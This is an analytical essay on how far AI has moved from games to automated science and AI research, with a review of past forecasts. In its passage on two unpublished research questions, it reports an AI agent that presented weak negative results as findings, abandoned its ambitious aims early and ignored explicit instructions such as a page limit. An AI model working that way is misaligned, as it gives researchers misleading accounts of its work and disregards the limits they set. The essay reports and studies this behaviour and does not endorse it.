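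2. It writes the code and runs the experiments. It starts with a basic working version, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It takes notes after each run.
3. It fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes and charts. It also spends 20 rounds looking for earlier work to cite.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

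The first version of the AI Scientist started from code that people had written and carried out its plan as a single sequence of steps. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that this often led to short-sighted experiments. The second version writes its own starting code and uses a tree search, running several versions of an experiment and building on the best one. AlphaGo could try out thousands of continuations before it played a move, but the AI Scientist has to run each experiment to learn the result.

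No rule determines whether a paper is good, so the Automated Reviewer serves as a substitute. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a conference. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its accuracy was 66%, averaged over accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers.

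However, the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers made opposite mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers accepted only 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected, and were much more likely to turn down a paper it had accepted. The AI Scientist's papers get higher scores from the Automated Reviewer with newer language models and with more computing. These scores are useful evidence of a trend, but they can't establish that the papers are good because the reviewer is so lenient.

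### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers for human review at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The organisers agreed to the test and told reviewers that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, putting its average above the threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, having agreed to withdraw any AI-generated paper. The other two papers scored below the threshold. Nature published the method and test results in March 2026.

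The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, two acceptances would be the most likely result, and one or none would happen about 22% of the time. One acceptance is therefore compatible with papers of ordinary workshop quality, or somewhat worse. The team itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that had not worked.

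People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose which three to submit. The test therefore shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it doesn't measure how often the system does so. Another company, Intology, had a paper by its system Zochi accepted in 2025 at the main meeting of a leading language-processing conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

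Even a main-conference acceptance is fairly weak evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted. Lu and colleagues avoided that problem by reporting all three of their submissions, all to one venue. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

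### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, a goal it had set itself the previous autumn. The claim is based on how its own staff use AI agents. People give the intern its tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, so it does not have to choose the research question.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who runs four agents for six hours each uses three agent-workdays. The ratio was below 1 until June, so use grew very quickly. But running time counts whether or not the agents solve the problem, so the ratio doesn't show how much the research staff's productivity changed.

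OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But people still stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so OpenAI could have a system that sometimes completes several days' work but often needs correcting on much shorter tasks.

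OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few people came. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. That could partly be because plans are short, since a decision to drop a project takes a sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

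### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The estimates use a scale that Epoch AI designed, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5.

| Level | Division of work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |
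| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing | Under 10% |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. At AL4, a person still chooses the task. Claude could therefore lead every task in a project that a person planned, so the 26% is not a share of projects that Claude ran.

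A measure with a cut-off can also rise faster than the ability it measures. Suppose a task reaches AL4 when Claude does "most" of it, meaning at least 75%, and Claude does 70% of the work on a large group of similar tasks. A new model that does 80% would move the whole group to AL4 at once. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's work was one level below AL4 in August, so the index could jump again after a fairly small improvement.

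Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, collected in July from internal messages and other work records and sorted into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The two copies could share biases, including a tendency to overrate Claude's part in the work.

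A list of older tasks would exaggerate the automation if people had moved on to new kinds of work that AI could not do. Anthropic checked for this with a comparison to tasks from January, which found no increase in entirely new human work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. But both companies measured their own work, and neither set of figures shows whether an agent could get from a research question to a good answer.

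### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could write a paper good enough for a top conference. They used two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave it the central question of each submission and asked it to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on these questions, graded the results.

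The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, computing power for experiments and full web access. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent's first ideas were quite close to those of the human researchers. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, decided they were wrong and presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It finished both projects with more than half its language-model budget unspent, and it ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on the paper's length.

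The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same objections that the authors later made, so a lack of feedback was not the main problem. AlphaGo's search would have moved to another branch after so many bad results, but the agent usually added a caveat to the text when it should have designed a better experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got a similar result, so the failures were not specific to one model or set of tools. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. It is good evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, but more capable models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so it may not describe the best agents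 at the end of the year.

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, for example, an agent edits the training code for a small language model, runs it, checks a fixed measure such as the model's error, and tries again. AlphaEvolve works on algorithms in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues cite several such tasks where agents have beaten human experts.

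The milestone dates depend on this difference. The first demonstration was the AI Scientist in 2024. By 2026, agents had reached expert level on some tasks with a fixed score, but not on the open-ended questions in this study. It is doubtful that the workshop paper counts as the first confirmed result, because conference reviewers are not expected to check every technical detail. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic use agents every day, but this does not count as routine use by outside scientists, because they work for the companies that build the agents.

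### Whether AI development has sped up

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

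Until November, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September it estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic then warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, a combined index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. By this measure, the company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

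The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's development to AI, and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training computing. METR thought people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

The estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true increase could be well short of a doubling. The estimate covers what METR calls "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Agents already do best on such tasks, and progress on open-ended research could be slower. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models that outsiders cannot test.

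Outsiders can't fully check the explanation either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full.

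On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document from the previous day, Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest released model, had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible, but the later one is partly a forecast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

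In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Even if the staff were right, progress would not have to be 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect of speeding up part of a process:

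overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast (p = 0.5, s = 12) and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the process would be only twice as fast. At Anthropic, Claude began writing code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

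Computing power may be another limit. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, other models were using about 85% of the freed computing power within a week. Researchers apparently had more experiments than their chips could run, and better agents would only add to the queue unless they also chose experiments more carefully. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

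## What carried over, and how long each step took

Protein structure is the only line of work that has passed all four milestones, and AI research has progressed the least. The figures in brackets are months since the first demonstration.

| Line of work | First demonstration | Expert level | First result confirmed by outsiders | Routine use by scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | December 2013 | December 2013 on three games (0); 2020 on all 57 (73–84) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
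| Go | October 2015 | October 2015 (0) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Protein structure | December 2018 | November 2020 (23) | Second half of 2020 (19–24) | By September 2023 (57) |
| Algorithm discovery | October 2022 | October 2022 (0) | October 2022 (0) | Begun, date unclear |
| Mathematical proof | September 2020 | July 2025 (58) | November 2025 or May 2026 (62 or 68) | Not established |
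| Laboratory science with language models | December 2023 | Not reached | 2025 (13–24) | Not reached |
| AI research | 2024 | Only on tasks with a fixed score | Not reached | Not reached |

AlphaFold took 23 months to get from its first win to expert level, then up to 34 more to reach everyday use, even though DeepMind released the predictions for free. The intervals for algorithm discovery are zero because a single record met all three criteria at once. Mathematics took 58 months to reach expert level counting from GPT-f, but would have taken 12 counting from AlphaProof in July 2024.

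### What one project took from another

Reinforcement learning carried over furthest. The Atari agent, AlphaGo, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof all learned from rewards, and so do current language models after pretraining. The main exception is AlphaFold 2, which did not learn from rewards.

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof reused AlphaGo's method of search guided by a network's estimates, with few changes. Hassabis also includes Gemini and Co-Scientist in this line of systems, and he credits Gemini's 2025 olympiad result to "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". Co-Scientist resembles AlphaGo only loosely, because its ratings come from debates that a language model judges, not from finished games.

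Nearly all of these projects also scored attempts with a verifier, but the verifiers came from outside games research. Biologists set up CASP, and Microsoft developed Lean to check that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times. Games research supplied good ways to use a verifier, but it can't provide one for a field that has none.

Computing power was easy to reuse because the same chips can train a Go program or a language model. People also moved between projects. David Silver, Aja Huang and Julian Schrittwieser worked on AlphaGo and, eight years later, on AlphaProof.

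Networks trained on games mostly did not carry over to science. DeepMind could not start AlphaFold from AlphaGo's network, which was trained only on Go. With language models, training for one task can now help with another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has played puzzle games, solved physics problems and helped with a proposal for quantum gravity. Hassabis expects specialised networks to remain in use as tools, with a general model calling AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure.

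Self-play hardly spread to science, since few sciences have an opponent or a winner. AlphaProof's practice on variations of a problem is the closest thing to self-play in mathematics.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) attributes the lasting success of some AI methods to the falling cost of computing. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that most AI researchers have worked as if the computing available to them were fixed. In his account, building in human knowledge gives the quickest gains over the few years of a typical project. As computing gets much cheaper, search and learning overtake methods that rely on human knowledge because they can use any amount of computing. His examples are chess, Go, image recognition and a 1970s speech recognition competition in which statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and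 the human vocal tract.

The Go programs got stronger as DeepMind removed human knowledge from them, but AlphaFold 2 succeeded with a lot of knowledge about proteins built in.

A defender of the Bitter Lesson could answer that the advantage is temporary, and there are signs of this. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* attributes a slowdown in the field to its reliance on clues from related sequences. According to the podcast Latent Space, AlphaFold tends to do poorly on antibodies, which lack useful sets of such sequences. The podcast also says that the developers of ESM, a rival family of models, left out the related sequences and relied on scale instead.

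Even if general methods eventually replace it, AlphaFold 2's specialised design has already given biologists several years of useful predictions. Sutton's argument is about which methods work best in the long run. Forecasters also want to know when a field will get its first useful system, and a specialised design can bring that date forward.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praises depend on a human decision to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network's structure, the training method and the labels. Later projects give Brooks's argument a good deal of support. For example, people invented AlphaTensor's game, and experts spent months working out how to score AlphaEvolve's attempts.

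Brooks also doubted that computing could keep growing, because some chip designers said the doubling time for a single chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty. Companies got round this by using many more chips at once. But he was right that much of the work would become too expensive for university departments.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) defends a version of Sutton's Bitter Lesson for automated research. It compares this research to fuzz testing, in which a program repeatedly changes the inputs to other software and uses the results to choose what to try next. A system can use general feedback, such as what happens when code runs, without people writing rules for each field. But the paper accepts that scientific validation may be expensive or partial, which limits how far the Bitter Lesson applies. Cheaper computing helps most when it increases the number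 of attempts that can be checked.

### The Era of Experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides the history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, agents learned from their own trials in games but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models learned a wide range of skills from text but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The coming era of experience is supposed to combine the two, with agents that learn for months or years from the results of their own actions.

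The main change would be in the rewards. If an AI system invents cake recipes, an expert could read each recipe and guess how good the cake will be, or someone could bake it and ask the people who eat it. Silver and Sutton call the expert's guess "prejudgement" and argue that a system trained on it cannot discover recipes that the expert underrates. Similarly, they argue that a system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have explained everything in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to get beyond them.

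Their best example is AlphaProof, which learned mainly from its own attempts at proofs, but this is still mathematics. Physics World's report on a talk by Silver likewise places his successes in "the virtual worlds of computer science and mathematics".

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal website, agrees that agents need contact with the world but objects that the theory leaves out learning from other people through language. The language model Gemini Deep Think did better at the 2025 olympiad than AlphaProof had the year before, which supports this objection. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum explains that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove any theorem missing from Lean, whereas Deep Think could use known theorems as a mathematician would. Text and experience probably both matter, since current language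 models learn from both.

Silver and Sutton also expect slow real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, to act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. Simulated trials may not avoid this delay. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’* quotes Sutton as saying that the world is "infinitely complex" and that any simulation of it is tiny by comparison.

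### Two opposite trends from the same history

Neither theory predicts how long a step should take, and choosing different dates can produce almost any trend. Both sequences below start with the Atari paper in December 2013 and end with the Riemann proof in November 2026.

| Dates in between | Intervals in months | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (March 2016), AlphaFold 2 (November 2020) | 27, 56, 72 | Slowing down |
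| AlphaFold 2 (November 2020), Co-Scientist (February 2025) | 83, 51, 21 | Speeding up |

Adding AlphaTensor (October 2022) and AlphaProof (July 2024) to the candidates gives ten possible pairs of middle dates. The intervals steadily lengthen with one pair, steadily shrink with three, and show no steady trend with six. Random dates would seem to show progress slowing down or speeding up a third of the time, because three intervals can fall in six orders, and in two of those they steadily lengthen or shrink.

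The dates also mark different kinds of achievement. December 2013 is a first demonstration, March 2016 is a win over a top professional, and November 2026 is a result that outsiders confirmed. February 2025 is only when Google described Co-Scientist. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in October 2015, and using that date instead would change the slowing sequence to 22, 61 and 72 months.

The 56 months from AlphaGo's match in Seoul to AlphaFold 2's results are the only interval that roughly shows how long a single project took, because DeepMind started work on proteins right after the match. The Riemann proof came 72 months after AlphaFold 2 but didn't build on it, so that interval isn't the length of a project.

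The starting date is just as debatable. The total is 67 years if counted from 1959, when Arthur Samuel of IBM published his work on a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. It is 34 years if counted from 1992, the year of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM. Silver and Sutton credit TD-Gammon's success to temporal difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward using later predictions. The Atari agent's update rule does this too, so 1992 is a reasonable starting date for the method, while 2013 is better for its use with deep networks and raw images.

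The total time also depends on the end date. If predicting protein structures counts as useful science, the move from games took about seven years, since AlphaFold 2 reached expert level 83 months after the Atari paper.

### Game programs with no scientific successor

Starting with AlphaGo also means starting with a success. Silver and Sutton list reinforcement learning systems that mastered five board and card games, several video games and Rubik's cube. Of these, the Go and chess programs led most clearly to scientific systems, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof. The Dota 2 project's training algorithm was useful for ChatGPT, but that link to science is less direct.

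IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but led to no comparable scientific system. It relied on deep search and special hardware, and learning did not play a big part, according to Sutton. IBM could not retrain it on another problem the way DeepMind retrained AlphaZero. In 1999, IBM announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer for studying protein folding, but it was designed to simulate the physics and did not solve structure prediction.

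DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Although it could learn and came from the company that had built AlphaGo, it did not lead to a comparable scientific system. One likely reason is that much of its design dealt with opponents, which protein prediction doesn't involve. For example, it trained against a league of other agents so that unusual strategies would not easily beat it.

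IBM's Watson is a more useful warning because IBM did try to move it from a game to medicine. In 2011, Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. It found possible answers in a large collection of text, scored the evidence for each, and answered if its confidence was high enough. Its engineers could tune the scoring on thousands of old clues with known answers.

IBM then worked with cancer hospitals on systems to recommend treatments, but there was no such list of answers for these decisions. Doctors can't see how a patient would have done on a different treatment, and the outcome of the chosen one may take years to learn. At Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, doctors trained Watson largely on invented patients and their own preferred treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe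 and incorrect. A separate project at MD Anderson in Texas cost about $62 million and never reached routine patient care, partly because it did not work with the hospital's new records system. IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business in 2022.

The New York doctors supplied what Silver and Sutton would call prejudgement. Hospitals often tested Watson by how frequently it agreed with their doctors, but such a test can't show that it chooses better treatments than they do. Watson also struggled with the abbreviations and gaps in medical records. Current language models read such records much better, but they don't make it any quicker to find out whether a patient survives.

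### Which feature best predicts a short interval

The obvious candidates are a cheap and reliable verifier, plentiful data and general knowledge from text. A cheap verifier matters because most new ideas are wrong. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaEvolve could be wrong eight times out of ten and still lead to new research with the other two ideas. If attempts run one after another, the average time to a success is:

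t / q

Let t be the time needed to make and check one attempt, and q the share of attempts that succeed. If q is 0.2, the first success takes an average of 5 minutes when each attempt takes a minute, and 60 weeks when each attempt is a 12-week trial. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the averages are about 17 hours and 230 years. Running trials in parallel would save time, but someone would have to pay for all of them.

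The verifier also has to be reliable. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that the programs researchers use to screen protein designs can produce false positives and reinforce their own biases. Suppose one design in a thousand works, and a program passes every working design and 1% of the rest. It will pass about ten bad designs for each good one, and a laboratory will have to tell them apart.

Plentiful data can partly replace an easy way to check answers, as the archive of measured protein structures did for AlphaFold 2. Few fields have such an archive, which may partly answer the title question of *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds*.

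Data has to cover what scientists want to know. Kohli describes GNoME, a DeepMind system trained on about 48,000 known stable materials. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them were stable enough to be promising. DeepMind estimated that this was equivalent to 800 years of progress. But a stable material is not necessarily useful, and Kohli says that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising candidates.

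General knowledge from text probably explains when AI's progress in mathematics took off. Lean, which checks proofs automatically, dates from 2013, years before AI could find difficult proofs. A verifier can only reward a success once the system produces one, and language models had read enough mathematics to produce some. But text doesn't explain why AI got so much further in mathematics than in medicine, because the same models have read about both.

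Comparisons within one field are the best evidence, since the models and their general knowledge stay much the same. In AI research, agents have beaten experts on tasks with a fixed score but have written poor papers on open-ended questions. In physics, GPT-6 Astra can solve almost any well-defined problem, but physicists still cannot tell whether the theory of gravity it helped develop is right. Zitnik draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where checking takes almost no effort, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

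A reliable verifier that takes few resources to run is therefore the best single predictor of a short interval, provided the system can already succeed occasionally. This conclusion rests on only a few lines of work. AI companies may have put more effort into mathematics than other sciences because a famous proof attracts so much attention. That would make the verifier look more important than it is.

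## How earlier forecasts turned out

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made some of the field's first dated forecasts in a 1957 speech, which they published the next year. They expected that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

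The chess forecast came true about 40 years later, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem forecast came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996, 39 years after the speech, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s question about the algebra of logic. If the theorem has to settle a problem that mathematicians in many fields had heard of, the best candidate is probably OpenAI's unit distance result of May 2026, about 68 years after the speech.

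Simon and Newell were extrapolating from first demonstrations. Their own program found proofs in logic, and they knew of another that played fairly good checkers and several that had learned the basics of chess. They warned their audience that there were still very few successful examples. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining those words.

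Simon never disowned the predictions. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he noted that he had been off by a factor of four on chess. But when the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a citation, Simon replied that he considered the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That assessment is fair if the aim was to name things computers would eventually do, but the forecasts didn't help anyone who needed to know when.

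### Go and the 2016 survey

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional Go player with the help of a handicap, guessed that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to win without one, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two years later, so Coulom's estimate was too long by a factor of about five. Simon's error was slightly smaller and in the opposite direction.

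Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had given much the same estimate in 2007, and he was nearly right. The two experts both said "ten years", seven years apart, partly because they meant that nobody yet knew how to do it. The strongest programs were improving steadily through better tree search, and neither man could have predicted the arrival of deep networks from that trend.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers that also asked about Go. About a fifth of the researchers contacted, 352 in all, responded. AlphaGo had beaten Lee before the survey, so the survey asked when a program could beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. AlphaGo Zero, which trained on millions of games, would not have qualified. Because of this condition, the answers can't be counted as a failed forecast of AlphaGo.

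Two of the survey's 32 milestones arrived by the start of 2022, both earlier than the respondents had expected. They had given a 50% chance that AI would win at Atari by late 2033, and it happened in March 2020. They had expected AI to beat top poker players by the middle of 2021, and that happened in July 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also compared the total number of milestones with the forecasts. The respondents' probabilities implied that about 3.9 milestones would arrive by the start of 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. Two is fewer than expected but within that range, so the survey as a whole does not show that researchers underestimated progress.

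### Betting on the olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, who had led the early work on learning from human preferences, argued about the pace of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. They wanted a measurable disagreement and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores.

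Christiano also worked out how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been:

(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.1

Christiano would have gained only about a tenth. Several commenters thought that even a doubling was too much for one event, especially since neither man had studied the question closely. Both had also given probabilities well below 50%, so one was just less surprised than the other.

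The exact terms of the forecasts mattered. Christiano required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, as Christiano discusses in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, but the algebra and combinatorics exception applied, so problem 3 counted instead, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025 the language models failed to solve problem 6. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problem by his own rule.

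Less prominent forecasters did better on the gold medal. One commenter on Christiano's post wrote in early 2022 that they had bet a play-money market down from 58% to 40%. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, published anonymously, describes a bet with real money. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median probability of about 2%, so their excellent records on politics and economics evidently did not help much here.

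### The Riemann Hypothesis

About a week before Alpöge released his proof, the combined forecast of users on the prediction website Metaculus was that the Riemann Hypothesis would remain unsolved until 2035. In July 2026 the forecast date had been in the 2040s, according to thezvi, who points out that many users don't keep their predictions up to date. Users probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

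Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* repeats the 2035 date without quoting the question behind it. The wording matters because Metaculus had several similar questions with very different answers. In November 2025, the 21 forecasters on "When will the remaining six Millennium Prize problems be solved?" put the solution of the Riemann Hypothesis at December 2059, while 230 people gave a 38% chance of a yes to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020).

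Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covered any Millennium Prize problem. Its median when 18 people had answered was August 2035, the same year as the separate Riemann forecast. The question required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof meets neither condition, so this forecast could still turn out to be right.

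In February 2026, traders on a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave a 75% chance to "no proof" and 20% to a collaboration between people and AI. This market's rules also required publication in a prestigious journal, so some of that 75% may have reflected traders' views of how slowly journals work.

Experts' forecasts were no better than the crowd's. Five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Claude's forecast was the worst. It put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, as thezvi reports. Its estimate did not allow for the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

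These forecasters had little to extrapolate from, because the Riemann Hypothesis had no partial score to track on the way to a proof. The clearest sign of progress was OpenAI's proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, which came only six weeks before the full proof.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters do much better when predicting only a year ahead on tests with a steady trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades a survey in which 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were hardly typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

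| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
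| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the largest error on any test was 20 points. The revenue forecast was much further off. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed revenue would triple at most, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8 times.

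People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the survey than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. A year of accurate forecasts about tests is therefore weak evidence of which group is right about the longer term.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, made much more detailed claims. It describes AI taking over AI research and then improving very quickly, with dates for each stage. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded the 2025 portion in early 2026. It estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, while most of the broader descriptions had held up. At that pace, a stage that the scenario placed two years away would take three. The group chose what to measure and how to score it, but it published a result that counted against its own forecast.

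### Tasks with a clear score, and everything else

Since about 2014, AI has repeatedly reached goals with a clear score sooner than people expected. Examples are Go, Atari, poker, the olympiad and the Riemann Hypothesis. The likely reason is that results can be checked reliably and with little effort, which also explains the short intervals between milestones. Under these conditions, AI can go from almost nothing to expert level in a year or two, so forecasters who look at the early failures foresee very little of this progress.

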